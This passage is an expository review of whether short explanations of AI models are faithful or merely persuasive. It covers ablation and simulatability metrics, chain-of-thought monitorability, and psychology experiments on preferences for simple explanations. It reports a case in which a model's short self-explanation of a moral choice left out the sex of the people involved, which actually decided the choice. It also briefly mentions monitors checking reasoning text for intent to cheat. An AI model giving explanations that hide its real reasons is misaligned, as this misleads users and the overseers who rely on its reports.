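# Are Concise Explanations of AI Models More Faithful, or Only More Persuasive?

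## What concise, faithful and persuasive mean, and how each is measured

People who use or study AI models often want to know why a model gave a particular answer. Reading the program does not help much, because a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, learns its behaviour from data and stores it as millions or billions of numbers that no programmer chose. An explanation replaces those numbers with a much smaller account, such as highlighted words in a patient's notes or a diagram of a few of the network's components. Jacovi and Goldberg point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that any such account loses information, because it only approximates the process it describes.

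People generally favour explanations with fewer causes, and designers of explanation methods often aim for short ones. A short explanation may be good because it keeps what mattered and drops the rest, or it may just be easier to believe. Telling these cases apart requires measuring separately how long an explanation is, how closely it matches the model's computation, and how it affects readers.

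A toy model shows how they can diverge. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The model answers yes when 3a + 2b + 2c − d is at least 3, and no otherwise. With all four inputs present, the score is 6 and the answer is yes. The shortest explanation that suffices is "because of a", since a alone scores 3. But without a, the other three inputs still score 3 and the answer is still yes, so b and c form a backup route. If only a and d are present, the score is 2 and the answer is no, because d is an inhibitor, an input that counts against the answer. A reader who relies on "because of a" gets both cases wrong.

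### Four kinds of explanation, and what makes each one short

A saliency map gives each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score meant to show how much it mattered to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute these scores. For example, one can delete a word and measure how much the output changes, or fit a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single input. A short saliency map highlights only a few parts of the input. When the map is reduced to a piece of the input text offered as the reason for the answer, researchers call that piece a rationale.

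A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned unit is called a latent, or feature, and researchers give it a label in words, such as "numbers in a list". "Concise" can mean that few latents are active on each token (a word or piece of a word) or that the label has few words. Researchers write the average number of active latents per token as L0.

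A circuit is a subset of a model's components that carries out a given behaviour. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) treats the whole network as a graph that runs from inputs to outputs, and a circuit as a part of that graph. The nodes are neurons, SAE latents or other units. A circuit is short if it has few nodes or few connections.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, and it is concise if it has few tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes it as working memory. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through text that the model has already written. Unlike the other three, the chain of thought is therefore part of the computation, so shortening it can change what the model does as well as what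 the reader learns. It is also an incomplete record, since some of the reasoning can stay in the network's internal activity.

These counts do not convert into one another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish between the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to state it (its description length), and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. A circuit of three SAE latents has fewer parts than one of ten neurons, but its full description may be longer because a reader needs the autoencoder to know what the latents are.

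### Faithful, plausible, persuasive

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausible if humans find it convincing. An explanation can be either one without the other. They give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then adds a paragraph explaining each of a model's decisions. The paragraphs would sound right but they would have no connection to how the model decided. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in a setting like a courtroom, where a judge could read a model's prediction of reoffending and mistake the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasons.

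Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model works. Showing that people do better at a task with explanations than without is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked better, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any simplified account will fail on some input.

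Some papers use "persuasive" to mean plausible, but it is more useful to call an explanation persuasive when it raises the reader's confidence in the model's answer, or agreement with it, whether or not the reader's judgement improves. Measuring this means comparing readers who saw the explanation with readers who did not, and separating the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. If agreement rises by the same amount in both, the explanation has persuaded people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *HIVE* (2021), which tested explanations of image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

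In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that match to suit its audience. Herman counts reducing complexity among the most common ways to make an explanation persuasive. For instance, one can fit a decision tree 40 levels deep to a model, then delete everything below level 10 so that people can read it. Classing every cut as persuasion seems too quick, because the deleted branches might hardly ever have changed a prediction, and one can check that. But since the cut was made to suit readers, their satisfaction with the smaller tree is no evidence that it still matches the model.

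### Tests that remove parts

The most direct check on a list of supposedly important parts is ablation: remove a part, or replace it with a neutral value, and see what changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales, turned this into two scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer on the full input x, and let r be the rationale. Then

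comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that removing the cited parts lowered the model's confidence in its answer. For sufficiency, a low score is good, since the model then produces nearly the same output from the cited parts alone.

The toy model has no probabilities, but we can count yes as 1 and no as 0. "Because of a" then gets a sufficiency score of 0, the best possible, and a comprehensiveness score of 0, the worst possible, because the answer is yes with all the inputs, with a alone, and without a. "Because of a and b" gets the best possible score on both, 0 for sufficiency because the two inputs give yes on their own, and 1 for comprehensiveness because the answer without them is no. "Because of b and c" scores just as well, even though it leaves out the input with the largest weight. None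 of these explanations mentions the inhibitor, and leaving it out doesn't worsen either score.

Longer rationales usually score better on both measures, because deleting them removes more of the text and keeping only them leaves more of it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the number of words at the average length of the rationales that humans marked, or average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. Their results also include a clear case in which the more plausible explanation was the less faithful one. On film reviews, they scored words for the same model using either the attention weights it computes internally or LIME, a method that fits a simple model to its behaviour near one input. The attention scores agreed better with the words that humans had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but removing the words that LIME ranked highest did more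 damage to the prediction (0.187 against 0.129).

"Absent" has an exact meaning in the toy model, but in a real network researchers have to choose what to put in place of a removed part. Mueller considers zero a principled choice only for units that are normally zero, as SAE latents are. The alternatives are the unit's average value over ordinary text, or its value on a slightly different input, such as "The managers" in place of "The manager" when studying how the model chooses between "is" and "are".

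A worse problem is backup, where several causes would each be enough to produce the effect. Mueller argues that tests of this kind systematically miss such causes. In the toy model, removing any one of the four inputs leaves the answer at yes, so someone who tested them one at a time and watched only the answer would conclude that none of them mattered. Circuit researchers have two criteria of their own for such cases, completeness for parts wrongly left out and minimality for parts wrongly kept.

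### Tests that ask for a prediction

Another way to test an explanation is to measure simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, the observer gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output on an altered input. The user studies in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) were, as far as its authors knew, the first to measure the counterfactual form for machine-learning models. The observer can be a person or a language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports experiments with both.

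Some inputs are easy to predict without any explanation, so raw accuracy flatters a useless one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer correctly predicts 70% of a model's answers without the explanation and 80% with it, the NSG is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33, which means the explanation removed a third of the errors. An NSG of 1 means the predictions were perfect with the explanation, 0 means the explanation did not change their accuracy, and a negative value means it made them less accurate.

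Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 language models that explained their own answers, using 7,000 pairs of similar questions on topics such as heart disease and staff turnover, with five other models as observers. NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. They also found explanations that misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. Its short explanation had left out the sex of the people, which determined the choice.

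An NSG depends heavily on which altered inputs the observer has to predict. Mayne and colleagues used real cases that differed from the original in at most two features. In the toy model, removing one or two of the four inputs gives ten such cases, and the model answers yes in seven of them. An observer who has seen only the original yes, and always guesses yes, is right in 70% of cases. An observer who has read "because of a" predicts yes whenever a is present. This observer avoids some of the first one's errors but still makes errors because of the backup and the inhibitor, and is also right in 70% of cases, so the NSG is 0. If the test covers all fifteen other combinations of inputs, the same explanation raises accuracy from 8 in 15 to 12 in 15, and its NSG is 0.57.

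The table gives the scores for "because of a" and two longer explanations, with NSG taken over the ten nearby cases.

| Explanation of the toy model's yes | Inputs cited | Sufficiency (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, or b and c together | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| a, or b and c together; d cancels a if b and c are both absent | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

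A real model may also not always give the same answer to a question. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* that if a model answers A to a question 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer with more than 60% accuracy, however good the explanation. For the three reasoning models they started from, the highest attainable NSG was between 64 and 73%.

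Researchers do not agree on what simulatability measures. Mayne and colleagues treat it as a test of faithfulness, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* treats it as a measure of usefulness. It avoids the main fault of asking people for their opinion, because researchers check each prediction against the model's actual behaviour. But it tests only the parts of the computation that affect the model's output on the chosen inputs. An explanation that got the inner workings quite wrong could still score well if it led to the right predictions.

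Monitorability is a narrower measure that applies to chains of thought. It is how reliably a monitor reading the reasoning text can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as an intention to cheat on a test. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds of test in current use. In the first, experimenters change something in the input that shifts the model's behaviour and check whether the monitor can infer the change from the text. In the second, they set problems with only a few possible solution paths and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model took. In the third, they ask questions where the answer is known to have a certain property, and the monitor looks for signs that the model used that property.

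Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, prefer monitorability to faithfulness because no one can yet read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process and compare the text with it. They grade the text on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Neither grade drops merely because the text is long. When they deleted paragraphs or key steps from good chains of thought, coverage fell sharply but legibility often stayed high, so a reader who judges by how well the text reads would often miss the deletion.

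How much text an explanation needs depends on the property being monitored. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that explaining a complex medical diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, but a model can admit in one sentence that a user's suggestion influenced its answer. A brief chain of thought can therefore be fully monitorable for one purpose and still be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in general. If the toy model's four inputs were considerations in a decision, the explanation "because of a" would be enough for a monitor checking for a but useless to one checking for d.

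### Choosing a hypothesis and summarising a mechanism

It is easy to defend short explanations with the respectable argument that simpler accounts are more likely to be right. Most philosophers accept that simpler theories are better, other things being equal, but they have defended this principle in very different ways (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simplicity*). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, justifies it for one well-defined task, learning from examples to sort things into two classes.

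Suppose a program must decide whether a photograph shows a seabass, using only the photograph's brightness and the size of its main object. Each photograph is then a point in a square, and a candidate rule is a curve that separates seabass from everything else. We want a rule with low true risk, which is the probability of error on a new photograph, but we can only observe the error on photographs that already have labels. The observed error is a less reliable guide to the true risk when the candidate curves are more flexible. Straight lines can split three points in all eight possible ways, unless the points lie in a row, but there are no four points they can split in all sixteen. Sufficiently wiggly curves can produce any labelling of any number of points, including labels assigned by coin toss. A perfect fit by such a curve is therefore no evidence for it, because some equally wiggly curve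 would have fitted random labels just as well. A good fit by a straight line to a hundred photographs is much stronger evidence, because no straight line fits most of the possible labellings well.

The theory makes this exact. If the class of rules is restricted enough, then with high probability every rule in it satisfies

true risk ≤ observed error + ε

where ε shrinks as the examples accumulate and is larger for more flexible classes. To keep the whole right-hand side small, one should accept a somewhat worse fit in return for a simpler class. Sterkenburg stresses that the argument does not assume that the truth is simple. It does assume that the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same source.

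The argument applies when someone is guessing at an unknown rule from limited data. Suppose an investigator has only some unreliable records of the toy model's answers. "Yes whenever a is present" fits most of them, and a rule with a dozen special exceptions fits all of them. The simple rule is the better guess, because some of the exceptions are probably recording errors. But an investigator who has the formula knows that the answer is no when only a and d are present. There is no noise to fit, so leaving d out of the explanation just removes a true statement, and the shortened formula gives the wrong answer on that input, one of the sixteen possible.

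People who explain neural networks both choose between rival hypotheses and summarise what they have found, often in the same study. A proposed circuit is a hypothesis, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research groups that analysed the same model and arrived at mechanisms that cannot both be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, which seems reasonable when choosing between such rivals. Dropping known components so that a diagram fits on a page is summarising, which the argument from noise does not support. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. When a component's measured effect is tiny and comes from a few hundred test inputs, leaving it out may be a sound guess that the effect was never real.

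Theories of causal explanation suggest that what a summary of a known mechanism may omit depends on the questions it has to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* presents James Woodward's view that an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed had things been different. An account of the electric field around a charged wire needs the charge density but not the wire's colour, because repainting the wire doesn't change the field. Michael Strevens likewise keeps only the factors that make a difference. Elliott Sober is more permissive and holds that one can always add detail without making an explanation worse, though this doesn't help a reader with limited time.

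By Woodward's standard, every account of the toy model could omit a fifth input with a weight of zero and lose nothing. An account could also omit the inhibitor d for a reader who will only see inputs in which b or c is present, because d never changes the answer in those cases, but not for a reader who may see a and d alone. Mueller makes a similar distinction for circuits. Someone who wants to edit or prune a model may need only the components that directly affect the output, but someone who wants to predict its behavior on new inputs also needs at least some of the components further upstream.

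## One disease or two: experiments on why people favour simple explanations

A short explanation rarely lists what it leaves out, so how readers respond to it depends partly on how they judge explanations in general. Psychologists have studied this mostly with invented diseases and faulty machines, because they can then decide how common each cause is. In most of these experiments, a simple explanation is one that names few causes.

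*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which people read that a woman felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They rated "she is pregnant" above the explanation that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. Early results like this were hard to interpret because people may have liked having a single cause, or may just have thought that the three causes in the other explanation seldom occur together. Lombrozo ran four experiments to separate these possibilities.

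### The alien patient

Participants imagined that they were doctors on the planet Zorg, treating an alien called Treda who had sore minttels and purple spots. One disease, D1, always causes both symptoms. D2 always causes sore minttels but never spots, and D3 always causes spots but never sore minttels. Nothing else causes either symptom. Participants then picked the explanation they found most satisfying from a list.

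In the first experiment, participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, and 96% chose D1 over the combination of D2 and D3. When Lombrozo asked why, 17% of those who had chosen D1 mentioned simplicity, 39% said D1 was enough to account for both symptoms, and 39% said it was more probable, usually because an alien seemed more likely to have one disease than two. This last reason may well be correct. If each disease independently affects one alien in ten, 10% of aliens have D1 and only 1% have both D2 and D3, so the 96% is not yet evidence of a bias.

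In the second experiment, 144 new participants learned how many of 750 aliens had each disease. D1 always affected 50. The numbers for D2 and D3 varied between groups, so having both was anywhere from fifteen times less likely to ten times more likely than having D1. In the third experiment, 108 people got the same information by watching slides of individual aliens, some of which tested positive. The table shows the four sets of frequencies used in both experiments. The third column is a benchmark, the percentage of people who would choose D1 if they chose each explanation as often as it was true.

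| Aliens with D1, D2, D3 (of 750) | Odds, D1 to "D2 and D3" | Benchmark | Chose D1, numbers given | Chose D1, slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 15:1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 50, 195, 214 | 9:10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 50, 268, 280 | 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 50, 610, 620 | 1:10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

People responded to the frequencies, but not enough. As a group, participants given the numbers behaved as though D1 had started out about four times as likely as the alternative (margin of error 2.3 to 6). The two-disease explanation therefore had to be about four times as probable before they treated the two as equally likely. The benchmark is also lenient, since a person who always chose the more probable explanation would never choose D1 in the last three rows.

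Poor arithmetic does not seem to be why people chose one disease. Of the participants given the numbers, 69% correctly solved a separate problem that required the same multiplication, and they were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the two diseases. They could have worked out the answer, but apparently many didn't think to, or didn't think the question required it.

Lombrozo also used the slides to test people's memory. About 7% of the aliens had D1. When the odds were 1:2 against D1, people who had chosen it recalled seeing it in 19% of aliens on average, and people who had chosen the two diseases recalled 8%. At 1:10 the averages were 29% and 10%, though that difference was not significant on its own. The two groups' estimates for D2 and D3 did not differ significantly.

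Perhaps those people had misremembered first and chosen D1 as a result. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) tested this by having some participants choose an explanation before estimating the frequencies and others estimate first. Among people who chose the simpler explanation when the evidence did not favour it, those who chose before estimating overestimated the evidence for it more. So committing to a simple explanation can change what people remember of the evidence, which makes it harder to notice that they were wrong.

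In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, doing the calculation for people changed their choices more than asking them to think about probability. At odds of 2:3, Lombrozo told one group that about 73 aliens had both D2 and D3, against 50 with D1. Only 17% chose D1, compared with 61% of the people who had seen the same odds without the figure for the pair. Another group didn't get that figure, but had to choose the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. In that group 46% chose D1, which is not significantly different from 61%.

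All three diseases exist on Zorg, and the participants only had to decide which of them this alien had. A scientist choosing between theories, however, is often deciding whether a new kind of cause exists. Lombrozo points out that arguments for simplicity in that kind of decision may not apply to diagnosing the alien. The statistical argument for simple rules is about guessing an unknown pattern from limited data, so it also gives no reason to prefer D1 when the frequencies are known.

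### Counting only the causes that nothing else explains

Suppose a man is tired and has lost weight because he has insomnia and has lost his appetite. One explanation is that depression caused both the insomnia and the loss of appetite. Another is that he is not depressed and the two arose independently. The first explanation involves three causes and the second two, yet the first may seem simpler because it leaves only the depression unexplained.

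Pacer and Lombrozo used diseases on Zorg to test which causes people count when they judge how simple an explanation is. In one version, a disease H could cause two further diseases, M and T, which together produced the symptoms. Participants chose between "H caused M and T" and "M and T arose independently, without H". If people count all causes, they should prefer the second explanation, which has two diseases instead of three, but 83% chose the first.

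In a comparison version, H could cause a single disease, T, which alone produced the symptoms. "H caused T" names two causes and "T without H" names one, but each leaves one cause unexplained. Here 44% chose "H caused T", which is not significantly different from an even split, so the total number of causes made no detectable difference. Both results fit the idea that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, a property Pacer and Lombrozo call root simplicity.

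The experiment was small, with 36 participants left after nearly half failed checks that they had understood the instructions. A larger one, with 291 participants, also showed people how often each combination of diseases occurred in a sample of 120 aliens. When one explanation had a single root cause and the other had two, people again chose the first more often than the frequencies warranted, as though they had started by giving it a probability of 69%. When each explanation had one root cause, their choices followed the frequencies. About half the recruits in this experiment also failed the checks, but the main results held when Pacer and Lombrozo relaxed the checks.

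People rarely gave simplicity as a reason for their choice. In the larger experiment, only 8% of their reasons mentioned it, and most of those supported the explanation with fewer causes in total. So when people call an explanation simple, they may mean a different property from the one that makes them choose it.

Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people prefer a single root cause, even when it is probably absent, because root causes are useful to know about. A doctor who knows that depression causes both problems can predict the two together and may be able to treat them together. If this is the reason, the preference should be stronger when the root cause reliably produces its effects, and a further experiment with 117 people found this. The frequencies were always 2:1 against the single-root explanation, but people chose it more often when almost every alien with H also had M and T than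 when fewer than half did. This preference might be sensible for deciding what to remember or treat, but it is still an error when judging which explanation is true of a particular patient.

### Causes that an explanation says are absent

"Treda has D1" could mean that Treda has D1 and possibly other diseases, or that Treda has only D1. Lombrozo used the first meaning to calculate the odds in her experiments. The two meanings can make different explanations more probable, even when the disease frequencies are the same.

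Suppose that, of 750 aliens, 50 have D1, 180 have D2 and 180 have D3, and that having one disease doesn't affect the chance of having another. The probability that an alien has D1 is 50/750 = 0.067, and the probability that it has both D2 and D3 is (180/750)² = 0.24² = 0.058. If we ignore any other diseases the alien may have, D1 is slightly more likely than D2 and D3 together.

Now suppose each explanation also rules out the diseases it doesn't mention. An alien with only D1 must lack both D2 and D3, so the probability is

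P(D1 only) = 0.067 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.039

An alien with only D2 and D3 must lack D1, which most aliens do anyway:

P(D2 and D3 only) = 0.058 × 0.933 = 0.054

The pair is now more likely. About 90 of the 750 aliens have both symptoms, and they divide up as follows.

| Diseases | Aliens with both symptoms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| D1 only | 29 | 32% |
| D2 and D3 only | 40 | 45% |
| D1 and one of the others | 18 | 20% |
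| All three | 3 | 3% |

A doctor who only needs to know whether to prescribe the drug for D1 can add up the probabilities in the three rows that include D1, and will find that Treda has about a 55% chance of having it. A doctor who needs the complete diagnosis should choose D2 and D3 only. Both are reasoning correctly, but it would be a mistake to use the first doctor's calculation to choose the complete diagnosis.

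Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, found that people often make this mistake. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Elliott Sober, they call an explanation agnostic if it takes no position on other causes, and atheist if it says that they are absent. When the three causes are independent, each with the same probability p, and always produce their effects, the odds of one cause against two are

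agnostic: p to p², or 1 to p

atheist: p(1 − p)² to p²(1 − p), or (1 − p) to p

The agnostic odds always favour the single cause, but the atheist odds favour it only when p is below one half. If each cause is present in 20% of cases, the odds favour the single cause by 5 to 1 on the agnostic reading and 4 to 1 on the atheist one. If each is present in 80% of cases, the agnostic odds still favour the single cause, by 5 to 4, but the atheist odds are 4 to 1 against it. A preference for one cause is therefore a good rule for rare diseases and faults, even for people who never consider which causes are absent, but it fails when the causes are common.

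In the first of three studies, 291 people read about problems such as museum clocks that ran slow and skipped hours. Misplaced spring-plugs could cause both faults, or worn gears could cause one and a winding malfunction the other. The explanations listed the absent causes explicitly, for instance "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)". Participants rated which explanation was more likely on a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favoured the single cause. When each cause was present in 20% of clocks, the average rating was 1.84. At 80%, it should have been equally far below zero, but it was 1.13. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo could classify 96 people by their probability ratings for the observed faults. Of these, 43% always favoured the single cause, and 14% correctly switched to two causes when the causes became common.

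A second study, with 389 people, made the absent causes harder to ignore. In one scenario, machine A needed four ounces of oil, machines B and C needed two each, and exactly four ounces were missing from the storeroom. Either only A had been refilled, or only B and C had. Refilling all three would have used eight ounces, so it mattered that the other machines were not refilled. In such scenarios, 34% of people switched correctly, compared with 16% when the extra causes would have made no difference to what was observed. But 52% still favoured the single cause every time.

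The third study, with 302 people, described the absences as causes. Instead of being on or off, each machine was in high-power or low-power mode, and each mode used a certain number of watts. On average, people favoured "A high, B and C low" by 2.19 when high-power mode was rare, and "B and C high, A low" by 1.89 when it was common. This is close to the full reversal that the probabilities imply. The numbers were no easier to combine, but the explanations no longer contained anything that looked like a mere absence.

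But neglect of absent causes can't fully explain the preference for simple explanations. In Pacer and Lombrozo's experiment, someone who ignored the words "without H" would be comparing "M and T" with "H, M and T". Every alien that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second can't be more likely. Yet most people preferred it. The low-power version of the machine problem removed the absent causes, but it also removed the difference in simplicity, because both explanations then described three active machines. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo accept that people might have preferred the single cause in the other versions partly because it was easier to process.

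### Fewer causes, or less effort?

An explanation with one cause usually takes less effort to read, remember and compare than one with two. People may be responding to that ease rather than to the number of causes. The preprint *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports evidence for this. The bias towards simple explanations disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation in a more accessible way, and also after people had seen several similar problems, although the number of causes stayed the same.

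The preprint also disputes Lombrozo's suggestion that people treat simple explanations as more probable before they look at the evidence. In its studies, when people estimated how common each explanation was beforehand, mathematical errors biased them towards the complex one. A bias towards the simple one appeared only in some of their judgements of how likely each explanation was, given the effects.

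This conflicts with an earlier result. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked 233 people how likely a random alien was to have one disease or a particular pair, without giving any frequencies. The average answers were 33% for the single disease and 23% for the pair. People may reasonably guess that one disease is more common than two when they have no numbers, but err in the opposite direction when they have to multiply. That would reconcile the two results, but nobody has shown that it is the reason.

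Ease of processing would explain why Lombrozo's fourth experiment had such a large effect. A doctor who reads that 73 aliens have both D2 and D3 can treat the pair as one item with one number, and compare it directly with the 50 who have D1. Ease less clearly explains the preference for a single root cause. "H caused M and T" names more diseases than "M and T arose independently", and is no shorter. It might still be easier to follow because a common cause links the two diseases, but then ease means something other than having few words or parts. Researchers would have to measure this kind of ease separately from the preference it is supposed to explain.

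*Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* also shows that an explanation can satisfy people more than its probability warrants. Participants rated either how probable or how satisfying the simple and complex explanations were, on a 100-point scale. In the first study, they also estimated how common each explanation was and how often it would produce the symptoms. After adjusting for those estimates, the simple explanation still scored about 28 points higher on both scales. In the second study, another 233 people received these figures instead of estimating them. The simple explanation's advantage in probability fell by half, to 13 points, but its advantage in satisfaction was 24 points, not significantly lower than before.

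People might rely on simplicity to save effort, or because they expect it to lead them to the right answer. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, a preprint reporting two studies with 766 participants, supports the second explanation. This is compatible with a bias towards simplicity, because a person can adopt a rule to be accurate and keep using it where it no longer works.

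### When people want more causes

With realistic material, people often prefer the more complex explanation. In one experiment, 235 Americans each rated an answer to a question about history, public health, law or social policy, most of them taken from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Answers with more root causes were rated higher in quality (correlation 0.64), as were longer answers (0.60). Word count no longer predicted quality once the analysis included how well written people found the answer, so they may not have liked the length itself.

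The causes in these answers can act together, whereas D1 and the pair of diseases are rival explanations. If poor schools, expensive housing and low wages all contribute to poverty in a town, an answer that names all three is more complete than one that names only the schools. So it is reasonable to want more causes, provided they are real. But ratings of quality don't measure whether the causes are real, and an answer with three plausible causes may satisfy readers even if two of them had no effect.

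Extra detail can help only so much, because two claims together can never be more probable than one of them alone. People sometimes judge otherwise. In a well-known experiment cited by Lombrozo, Tversky and Kahneman asked how likely the United States was to break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. People gave a higher probability when the question added that the break would follow a Soviet invasion of Poland. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe, even though the break could also happen without an invasion.

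In 2020, Lim and Oppenheimer proposed that people look for complexity matching, expecting complicated events to have complicated explanations and simple events to have simple ones. This could lead people to prefer either kind of explanation, depending on the event. The expectation has some merit as a rule of thumb, since a war probably has more causes than a flat tyre. But a complicated event can start from one fault, as when a broken component stops a factory. *Inside Ockham's Razor* notes that this line of work relies on people's own ratings of complexity, which may reflect the amount of detail or the number of mechanisms as well as the number of causes. Results based on these ratings therefore don't directly contradict those from the Zorg experiments.

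A more general account comes from Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*. They argue that people use two rules of thumb that pull in opposite directions. Simple explanations seem more likely before one looks at the evidence, and complex explanations seem to fit the evidence better. Both considerations belong in a correct calculation:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × ratio of the fits

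Here the fit of an explanation is the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a plane crash. Suppose either a failed landing system or a wing failure together with an engine failure could have caused it. Each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If either explanation would make a crash certain, both fit equally well, and the single failure is 1,000 times as likely. Now suppose witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine. The crash and the smoke together would have a probability of 1 in 10,000 if only the landing system had failed, but would be certain if the wings and engine had failed. The odds of the single failure against the double failure become 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10, so the two-failure explanation is ten times as likely.

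On this account, the preference for simplicity should be strongest when causes always produce their effects, as on Zorg, because all the explanations then fit equally well. Two of the five studies by Johnson and colleagues confirmed that the preference was stronger in such cases than when causes only sometimes produced their effects. Two others found that it was stronger for physical systems than for social ones, which people tend to think have more causes. This adjustment is sensible to the extent that social events really do have more causes.

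The rule about fit can also mislead people. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people chose curves to describe points on a graph, the task where the statistical argument for simplicity is strongest. People tended to choose curves that were too complex, and thought that the more complex curves passed closer to the points even when they didn't.

*Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* found the opposite judgement about fit. Its participants thought one disease was more likely to produce both symptoms (81%) than two diseases were (66%). In a follow-up, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found both patterns and attributed the difference partly to what the scenarios implied about whether symptoms occur together. If a disease produces each of two symptoms in half of its cases, a patient with the disease has a 50% chance of having both when the symptoms always come together, but only a 25%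 chance when they occur independently. The chance is also 25% for two diseases that each produce one symptom half the time. One disease can therefore fit the evidence better than two, or equally well. It can also fit worse. For example, a cold explains sneezing but seldom a stomach ache, while an allergy and a stomach virus together account for both.

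## Short and long AI explanations in front of readers

The diagnoses in the Zorg experiments were one line long whether they named one disease or two, but a language model's explanation can run from one sentence to several pages. Most experiments on such explanations vary the number of words. Most of the results suggest that shorter text makes readers less confident in the model's answer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if concise explanations were more persuasive.

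Nearly all of these explanations give reasons to accept an answer, and few describe how the model reached it. The experiments can therefore show whether an explanation persuades or helps readers, but not whether it is faithful.

### Confidence and discrimination

Suppose a reader is on average 60% confident in a model's right answers and 50% confident in its wrong ones. If a longer explanation raises both figures by 15 points, the reader becomes more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. If the explanation instead raises confidence in right answers to 75% and lowers confidence in wrong ones to 35%, discrimination improves, but average confidence stays at 55% when half the answers are right.

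A common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a reader was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A reader is well calibrated, by contrast, if about 70% of the answers they rate at 70% are right. Adding 15 points to every rating would improve an underconfident reader's calibration and worsen an overconfident reader's, but the AUC would stay the same.

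Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both confidence and discrimination in 301 people. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. The long version had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For the short version, they told the model to use as few words as possible, which gave medians of 24 to 34. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with a median of nine words. Each length came in three degrees of expressed confidence: "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure".

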